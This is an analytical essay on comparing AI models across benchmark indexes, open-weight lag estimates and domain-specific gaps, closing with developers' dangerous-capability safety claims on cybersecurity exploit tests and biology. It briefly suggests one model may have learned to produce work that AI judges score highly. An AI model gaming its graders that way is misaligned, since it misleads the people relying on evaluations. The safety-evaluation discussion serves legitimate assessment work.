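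Individual tests explain part of the difference. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 7.0 points on GDP.pdf and by 7.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each test has a weight of 10%, so together they contribute 1.4 points in Astra's favor. AutomationBench-AA also favors Astra, but its weight is only 5%, and Fable 5.1 leads on AA-Briefcase. On version 4.1.1, Fable 5.1 led by 4.5 points, with 65.7 to Astra's 61.2, according to the AI software company Vellum. More than half of the change therefore probably came from older tests that Artificial Analysis dropped or gave less weight, such as GDPval-AA.

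Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 one day after publishing its first results for Astra. It said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that models were improving too quickly to keep waiting. GPQA Diamond was saturated, and Artificial Analysis wanted more tests with private tasks or answers, which are harder for developers to train for. Version 4.2 raised these tests' share of the weight from 20% to 40%, and version 4.3 raised it to 45%. The reasons for the update are good, and it did not only help OpenAI. It added AA-Briefcase, on which Anthropic's models lead, and Fable 5.1 remained first on version 4.2.

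The updates also widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, from 4 points on version 4.2 to 6 on version 4.3. Astra leads by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is worth 1.9 points on the index.

Smaller updates can also matter. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

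The gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 was much more stable. Opus 5 led by 61 to 60 on version 4.1, by 63 to 62 on version 4.1.1 and by 51 to 50 on version 4.3. The versions share many tests, so the three results aren't independent, but the gap doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. A tie that appears on only one version, like the one between Fable 5.1 and Astra, is weaker evidence that two models are close.

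By October, with version 5.0, Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised every test that was in the index in June. Anyone who quotes an index score should therefore name the version, and anyone comparing two models should use scores from the same version.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores, rather than setting weights by hand. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some Google DeepMind safety researchers worked on the paper. Google's own models appear in the index, but Epoch AI controls the index and publishes its code.

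According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. For example, WeirdML (a test of machine-learning programming) and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

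Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. A score of 160 means nothing on its own, but the formula can convert a gap between two models into an expected difference on a benchmark. With scores of 161 and 159, Fable 5 should lead Opus 5 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 by about 4 percentage points if the slope is 0.08 and by about 10 if it is 0.21. A two-point gap on this index can therefore correspond to a difference on a single benchmark that exceeds a 5-point equivalence margin.

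**Missing results.** Few models have a score on every benchmark, so Epoch fits the formula to whatever scores exist. Suppose a candidate scores 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and the reference model scores 50% on another with a difficulty of 160. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula gives the candidate a capability of about 154 and the reference model 160. The reference model gets the higher capability despite its lower score because its benchmark was harder. Epoch can estimate the difficulties from other models that have taken both benchmarks, so the candidate and reference model don't need to share any.

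A score near 0% or 100% is consistent with a wide range of capability levels, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This excludes the least reliable estimates, but four scores are still few, and they may all come from the same domain.

Selective reporting by developers can also bias the estimates, because the formula cannot account for unpublished results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish a model's scores whether they are good or bad.

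The choice of benchmarks affects the result even without official weights. The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, including head-to-head tests of knowledge work such as GDPval-AA. This may be one reason Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart when Epoch graded them on its own work.

Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each model, but testing a claim that two models are close requires an interval for the difference between them. Anyone who runs Epoch's code can calculate one. The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capability estimates, each with one estimate per model, and a tester can subtract one model's estimate from the other's in every set. A difference smaller than the equivalence margin in 95% of the sets is good evidence that the models are close on average.

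### Scores for a single domain

Epoch also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that domain. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for that domain Epoch first adds 34 of them and repeats the whole fit.

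On these indexes, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company that builds software and looked only at the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purposes.

Artificial Analysis found the same order on its Coding Agent Index, where Fable 5.1 scored 70 and Astra 67. The agreement makes the result more convincing, although a point doesn't mean the same thing on the two scales. But Astra led by 7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so coding isn't a single skill either. Astra did better against Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index than on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, perhaps partly because the Intelligence Index has had no separate mathematics test since January 2026.

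Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering don't show that it is better at mathematics, because Epoch rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. If GPT-5 was a huge improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but only a modest one in software engineering, the rescaling would turn both improvements into 20 points, and each point would represent more progress in mathematics than in software engineering. For the same reason, the domain scores can't show which field AI is advancing in fastest, and a 3-point lead in one domain isn't necessarily as large as a 3-point lead in another.

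The scores show how a model's strengths compare with those of other models. Astra's mathematics results are roughly what Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 170, and its software results are what it would expect from one with 164. Astra is therefore stronger in mathematics than in software relative to other models, but it isn't necessarily better at mathematics than at software. Similarly, a student who beats 95% of the class in chemistry and 80% in history may still know more history than chemistry.

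Domain scores are also less certain than overall scores because they use fewer benchmarks. Epoch requires only two per domain. It estimates an uncertainty interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample from a model's benchmark results, in which the same result can appear more than once, and recalculating the score. A model with two results has only three possible samples (either result twice, or one of each), so the interval is only a rough guide.

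Saturation adds to the uncertainty at the top of the scale. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 96% and 98% corresponds to 7 points of capability. Astra's record in mathematics probably reflects a real strength, but nearly saturated benchmarks can't measure its size well.

Epoch repeats the fit as new results arrive, and warns that a model's overall score may also shift slightly even if nobody has tested that model again. In October, Epoch scored Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166.

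The biggest limitation of using Epoch to test a claim about coding, science and knowledge work is that it has no separate index for the last two. The tie between Opus 5 and Fable 5 in software engineering therefore supports only the coding part of Anthropic's claim.

### Gaps measured in months

Analysts can also use an index to express a gap as months of lag. They often do this to describe how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best proprietary ones.

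*How far behind is open-source AI?* takes each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis index and finds the earliest proprietary model with the same score. Epoch AI has calculated an average lag on its general index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds estimates for cybersecurity and for a test in which models reason about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones. The estimates range from about three months to ten:

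| Basis of the estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most informative, because it comes from a single analysis. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the lag measured on public tests is too short. But private tests may also cover different skills, so training for the benchmarks may not explain the whole difference.

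Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponded to an average gap of 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Opus 5 trails Fable 5 by 2 points, which would be about one month of progress at 2 points per month.

This conversion is approximate because the best score rises in jumps. Suppose the best proprietary score is 150 in January, then rises to 152 in February and 160 in June. An open-weight model released in July with a score of 152 is five months behind, since a proprietary model reached that score in February. With a score of 153, it would be one month behind, because no proprietary model reached 153 before June. A one-point difference, which could easily be noise, changes the lag by four months.

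The choice of benchmarks can even determine whether a model appears to lag at all. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looked at the 35 benchmarks that the Chinese company Moonshot published for its open-weight model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Someone who picked four of those 12 could truthfully report that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on every benchmark they used.

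Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own average of four benchmarks, which cover web research, command-line work, customer support and coding. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of Anthropic's products and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 ranked fourth and Kimi K3 was not in the top six.

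Cloutier and colleagues also measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with the first proprietary model of each era, and find that this time has halved from one era to the next. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, it took 4.8 months if the first model was Opus 4.5 and 6 months if it was GPT-5.2. Only the shorter time is close to half of 8.5, so the trend depends on a debatable choice of first model, and three eras are too few to predict the next one.

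Measuring from release dates can also make the lag look shorter than it is. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a 114-day delay for the model behind Fable 5. If one developer tests a finished model for months and another releases its model almost immediately, the second can appear to be catching up even if its research is no faster.

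## Why the gap between two models differs from one domain to another

A language model that beats another at coding will usually beat it in science too. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's overall level is therefore a good guide to its performance in any one domain, but a candidate can still match the reference model in coding and trail it elsewhere.

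### How much of the variation is shared

Researchers estimate the shared part with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests. It is a way to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together.

One ability usually explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70%, and finds up to two smaller factors that explain more than chance would. The highest figure, 90%, is from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used only 19 models and five benchmarks. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a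 test of writing short programs, and on the academic exam MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest share, about half, perhaps because its benchmarks also cover images, video and computer use.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also tested whether several abilities predict scores better than one. It used Artificial Analysis's results for 96 model configurations (a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. For each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, Zhu predicted the scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant with the prediction methods that fit best. With two other methods, the average did better.

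All these shares probably overstate how much two current models have in common, because the samples mix old models with new ones, and new models are better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to show that the drop was real. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard was largely a stand-in for model size.

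Two models with the same general ability can still score far apart on a benchmark. Suppose general ability explains 75% of the variance in models' scores, and those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The other 25% then corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 × √0.25 = 10 points per model. The gap between two models with exactly the same general ability has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 points. Some of this is measurement error, and two models from one developer probably have similar strengths, so the gaps between them should be smaller. But a buyer can't conclude from a 75% share that two models with the same index score are close in every domain.

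*DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, measured such gaps. On reasoning tests, a model's overall level typically differed from the average by about 6 points, but its score on a particular benchmark typically deviated by another 12. On tests of knowledge and language understanding, the overall level accounted for two-thirds of the variance.

A recent extension of Epoch's index scores each model on four abilities instead of one. These are solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and answering questions like those in older tests. The extension predicts held-out scores much better than a version with one ability. But the data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the developers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family tend to improve on older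 ones. The extension also includes human test-takers, who easily solve some puzzles that are hard for models, so part of the advantage of using four abilities may come from differences between people and models.

### One ability or many

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the high correlations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them.

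The early history of language models supports the first explanation. Models that had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text beat systems designed for particular language tasks. Larger models also tend to be better in all domains. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted by Willison (2026), calls performance "incredibly multidimensional" but says that model size alone explains much of the variation.

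Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries supports the second explanation, because it would make less sense if a gain in one field reliably carried over to others. Epoch notes that this isn't conclusive, since specialized training could turn out to transfer well.

The number of factors depends heavily on the statistical rule used, so counting them won't settle the matter. Zhu's rule kept one factor, whereas, according to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. A better test is to change a model's training in one field and see how its performance changes in the others.

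### Training emphasis

A developer has limited computing power and data, and has to decide which skills to train most. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models' scores reflect this. When Epoch removed general ability from its data, the largest remaining pattern was that some models did better than expected on agentic tasks and worse on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all Claude models, and the five that fit it least were all OpenAI's. Epoch therefore named the pattern "Claudiness", although it was only borderline significant.

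Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same profile using its domain indexes, with most generations of Claude scoring above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The general level is a kind of average, so a model that scores above it in one field must score below it in another. Part of the weakness in mathematics may therefore just reflect the strength in software.

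The mathematics gap may be narrowing. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within one point of their overall level in mathematics, closer than earlier Claude models. Anthropic may have trained them more on mathematics, but Epoch requires only two mathematics benchmarks per model, so the change could also be noise. The software advantage has mostly continued, with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both scoring two or three points higher in software engineering than overall, though Fable 5 scored the same on both.

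This profile is only a correlation, since Claude models differ from OpenAI's in size, design and data, any of which could have caused it. Moonshot came closer to an experiment when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, and traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model practices tasks and successful attempts become more likely.

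Moonshot removed the security data from both stages before the public release and kept the general coding tasks. On its in-house hacking test, a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The two versions had the same developer, the same starting model and nearly the same training, so the removed data is the most likely cause of any real difference. Comparing two companies' models would not isolate the cause as well.

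The result is much weaker than the design. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, so the test probably has 21 tasks. If so, the version with the security data solved 19 and the released model solved 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Even if the version with the security data solved every task the released model solved, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.50.

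The improvement over Kimi K3 is better supported. K3 would have solved seven tasks, so the released model solved ten more, even though Moonshot had removed the security data from its additional training. Most of the gain apparently came from training on other work, such as general coding. Moonshot's results are therefore better evidence that skills transfer within software than that hacking is a separate ability. However, K3 may already have learned about security in its earlier training, and the additional training may have taught the released model to use that knowledge.

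### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded. A model can attempt a coding problem thousands of times, and each attempt either passes the tests or doesn't. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, because it may take years to find out whether it was good. Models should therefore improve faster at coding and mathematics than at work that depends on judgment.

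METR's latest results suggest that AI progress varies by task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of AI progress in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress on some other abilities was still exponential.

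The lack of automatic checks may not be the only reason for this weakness. Models also have less training material on designing good AI evaluations than on writing code, and METR's staff may have high standards. Comparing a model with people also doesn't show how far apart two models are. Epoch's tests of models on its own work provide more direct evidence. They separated Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra much more clearly than Epoch's index of mostly automatically scored benchmarks did.

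### Size and rare facts

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model of almost any size can easily learn a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but a fact that appears in only three is harder to learn, and a smaller model has less room for it. Sanders likewise predicts that larger models are generally more reliable and better at recalling obscure facts.

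Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Opus 5 is probably smaller than Fable 5, since it costs half as much per token. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5 on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, even though it scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index as a whole. But the two models were almost level on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, perhaps because Opus 5's better reasoning made up for its weaker recall.

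Search tools should help a smaller model catch up, because it can look up what it doesn't remember. Tools raised Opus 5's score on that exam by one point more than they raised Fable 5's, a difference in the predicted direction but too small to show much. A tester could get clearer evidence by asking both models about obscure facts, with and without a document that contains the answers. If the gap disappears when both models have the document, a difference in recall caused it.

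### Task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the best models at the time had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and software. Their horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate.

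Apart from a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, METR's formula is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

where *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks, *β* is about 0.6. Suppose the reference model has a horizon of four hours and the candidate one of two hours. On two-hour tasks they score 65% and 50%, a gap of 15 points. On tasks of seven and a half minutes they score 95% and 92%. The same two models look closer in a domain that consists of short tasks, although the gap in log-odds is 0.6 in both cases.

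Length can also increase the real gap between models if a single mistake ruins the whole task. Suppose the reference model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the candidate 99%:

| Steps in the task | Reference model | Candidate model | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 24 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% | 7 | 2.6 |

A difference of half a percentage point per step is hard to notice on short tasks, but on the longest ones the reference model succeeds 12 times as often. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew in log-odds on the harder version of Terminal-Bench, which is consistent with this explanation, but the tasks in the two versions differed in more than length.

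A tester can check whether task length explains a larger gap in one domain by comparing the models only on tasks that take people about the same time. This works only if human time predicts how hard the tasks are for models. METR found a strong relationship between the two in competitive programming, but little or no relationship between the length of a video and the difficulty of questions about it. On a benchmark of freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict success either.

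In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 software tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Matching a 5-minute coding task with a 20-minute one would therefore do little harm, but matching a 30-minute task with a five-hour one would. The relationship between length and difficulty may be different for science tasks.

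Time horizons are also too imprecise to show that two models are close. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect two models on the same tasks about equally, so it matters more when comparing domains than when comparing models.

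### Tools and images

A model may know what to do but misread a screenshot or click in the wrong place. METR cites a finding from OSWorld, a test of computer use, that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. But time horizons were also very short on WebArena, where models got a text version of each web page, so poor clicking can't be the whole explanation.

Tasks that involve images don't all require the same skill. In Epoch's data, the Claude models did relatively well at operating computers but relatively badly at answering questions about videos and at visual puzzles. A candidate that is close to the reference model on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, may therefore misread a technical drawing. The simplest check is to give both models the same problem once as an image and once as an accurate text description. If the gap is much smaller with the text, it is probably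 caused by differences in how well the models read images, not in how well they reason.

Targeted training seems to narrow the gap in the domains it covers. OpenAI emphasized visual reasoning and computer use when it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model smaller than Sol and Astra. In a comment that Willison quotes, Sanders described Terra as similar to both larger models on vision and computer use, probably better at technical communication, and "a bit worse on most other things". This is one employee's impression, but he had no obvious reason to undersell the more expensive models.

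### Differences that come from the measurement

A tester should check that the gap between two models really is larger in science than in coding before trying to explain why. Suppose the reference model leads by 2 points in coding and 7 in science, and each gap has a standard error of 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The 5-point difference could easily be due to chance, even though the science gap is statistically significant on its own and the coding gap isn't.

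A lack of headroom can also make the gap look smaller in one domain. CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an older model than K3, on the same benchmarks. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from its scores:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
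| MMMLU | Academic knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.2 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | 63.0 | 56.2 | 6.8 | 0.28 |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 50.5 | 15.1 | 0.63 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 1.43 |

The gap is larger in coding than on MMMLU in percentage points but slightly smaller in log-odds, so headroom can explain the larger percentage-point gap in coding. It can't explain the large gaps in cybersecurity, which are still the largest in log-odds. Log-odds aren't a perfect scale of ability, though. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no score is, because equal steps on a test can correspond to very unequal steps in what a model can do.

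Scoring rules often differ between domains too. A program usually grades code as right or wrong, while a report may get partial credit from a judge. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Some of the apparent difference between coding and knowledge work may therefore come from stricter judging of the knowledge work.

Models refuse tasks mostly in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so refusals can create a gap there and nowhere else. Comparing only the tasks that neither model refused removes this effect, but the result then applies only to topics that the models' filters allow.

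| Possible cause of a larger gap in one domain | Check |
|---|---|
| Headroom | Compare the gaps in log-odds, then repeat the test with harder tasks |
| Scoring rule | Score both domains with and without partial credit |
| Refusals | Drop every task that either model refused, for both models |
| Task length | Compare only tasks that take people about the same time |
| Recall of rare facts | Put the necessary facts in the prompt |
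| Images | Replace each image with an accurate description |
| Practice on automatically checked tasks | Have experts judge work in both domains by the same standard |
| Training emphasis | Train two versions of one model, with and without the relevant data |

Only the developer can do the last check.

### Where a smaller model should catch up

These explanations predict different strengths and weaknesses for a smaller model that a developer trains to approach a larger one. Opus 5 is a useful case because outsiders have compared it with Fable 5 on so many kinds of work:

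| Explanation | Where the smaller model should catch up | Where it should lag | Opus 5 compared with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training emphasis | Work that many customers pay for | Fields the developer neglects | Close or ahead in coding and office work |
| Automatic checks | Coding, mathematics, updating records | Writing, research judgment | Level in coding, behind in writing |
| Size | Reasoning with the facts provided | Obscure facts without search | Behind on AA-Omniscience |
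| Task length | Short tasks | Long projects | Ahead on two tests with long tasks |
| Tools and images | Skills with targeted training | Skills without it | Ahead in computer use |

The results on factual recall and writing fit this explanation best. Professional writers preferred Fable 5's work in Surge AI's test, and a program can't easily reward good prose. Opus 5's lead on GDPval-AA fits less well, because that work is also hard to check automatically. But a language model judged that test, and Opus 5 may have learned to produce work that such judges score highly.

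Task length has been the least reliable predictor of the gap. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on the long tasks of both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Briefcase. However, some users still prefer Fable 5 for long projects, and Anthropic considers Fable 5's underlying model stronger at long biology research. Fable 5's safety filters may have lowered its Terminal-Bench score. Opus 5 is also newer, and a few weeks of improvement in training methods may matter more than a difference in size.

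Kimi K3, which isn't small but was following stronger models, shows a different pattern. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind the leading models in cybersecurity and mathematics. Its lag in mathematics is evidence against the idea that models catch up fastest wherever a program can check the answers. A developer also has to choose to train on those tasks, and Moonshot may have focused more on the tasks that popular benchmarks cover.

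The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports another explanation, from the US science adviser Michael Kratsios. He accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. This would mainly transfer the skills that appear in those answers. Because Fable's filters redirect many cybersecurity requests, Kimi K3 would have learned little about that field from them. The cybersecurity gap fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, since Moonshot could also have trained the model less on security. The filters also wouldn't explain why Kimi K3 was behind in mathematics.

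## When closeness is part of a safety argument

Developers also compare a new model with an earlier one to decide how much protection it needs. If the new model is no more dangerous, the developer can argue that it needs fewer tests or lighter safeguards. Anthropic made this kind of claim in the announcement where it called Opus 5 close to Fable 5. It wrote that Opus 5 "does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that can help attackers as well as defenders or researchers.

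A model slightly weaker than Fable 5 would satisfy both the claim made to buyers and the safety claim, but the two claims need opposite tests. Buyers need evidence that the model isn't much worse than Fable 5, as in a non-inferiority test. For the safety claim, the developer has to show that the model isn't more capable than Fable 5 in dangerous fields. A buyer who trusts a false claim can usually switch back to the old model, but a developer who relies on a false safety claim may give the public a dangerous ability.

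When poor testing lowers the candidate's score, for example through a weak harness or a refusal, the commercial claim becomes harder to support and the safety claim becomes easier to support.

### Cybersecurity

Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the reference model for its safety claim. Anthropic also built the OSS-Fuzz evaluation, in which a model has to find a vulnerability in open-source software without hints and then develop an exploit, code that uses the vulnerability for an attack. The test has about 830 targets from 228 projects. Crashing the program through a memory error earns 0.2 points, and taking control of it earns 1.0. In the table, any score above zero counts as finding a vulnerability.

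| Test | Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a vulnerability found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
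| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities about as often as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, but McNemar's test gives a p-value just under 0.05 even if the two models exploited entirely different targets, and a lower one if the targets overlapped. The 36-point gap on Firefox is much stronger evidence. Opus 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8, although Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a dangerous skill has stayed the same just because nobody tried to improve it.

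The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it "similarly capable" to Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended ones. Opus 5 took over one company network in eight of ten attempts. On a second, better-protected network it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5, though neither model finished.

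The institute's verdict does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's tests. The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need to write a difficult new exploit. But given the verdict, "behind Mythos 5 in cybersecurity" is too broad, because Opus 5 is behind at developing exploits and roughly level at some other parts of an attack.

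### Biology

The evidence that Opus 5 is behind in biology is weaker. On virology questions that include images, Opus 5 scored 59%, Mythos 5 56% and Opus 4.8 47%. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped create two more tests with unpublished data. In one, models had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 under all five sets of conditions. In the other, which involved designing RNA sequences, the two were about equal at design and Opus 5 was slightly better at prediction. Opus 5 fell slightly behind on most measures when both models could study earlier attempts and their scores.

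Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model, mainly because it handled longer research better. In a small experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal, and the other produced nothing. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

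With only three runs, the single success would have gone to Mythos 5 a third of the time even if the models were equally likely to succeed. The two failures had the same cause, which makes them more informative than the count alone. But a user might be able to prevent such failures by limiting the time spent on checks, so they don't show that Opus 5 lacks the necessary knowledge.

Anthropic also ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5, on the grounds that the model was behind Mythos 5. It held no sessions in which experts tried to draw out dangerous help, and ran no trials of how much the model helped human participants. Anthropic's reasoning is partly circular, because those sessions and trials could have shown whether Opus 5 was behind. The automated tests put it level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead, and Anthropic warns that such tests may miss what a model can contribute to real research.

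### The safeguards that followed

For cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Opus 5 filters similar to Fable 5's, except that they allow Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities. They still block penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic associates more with attackers. Anthropic expects the filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In tests they caught nearly as many harmful requests, so most of the reduction should come from interrupting legitimate work less often.

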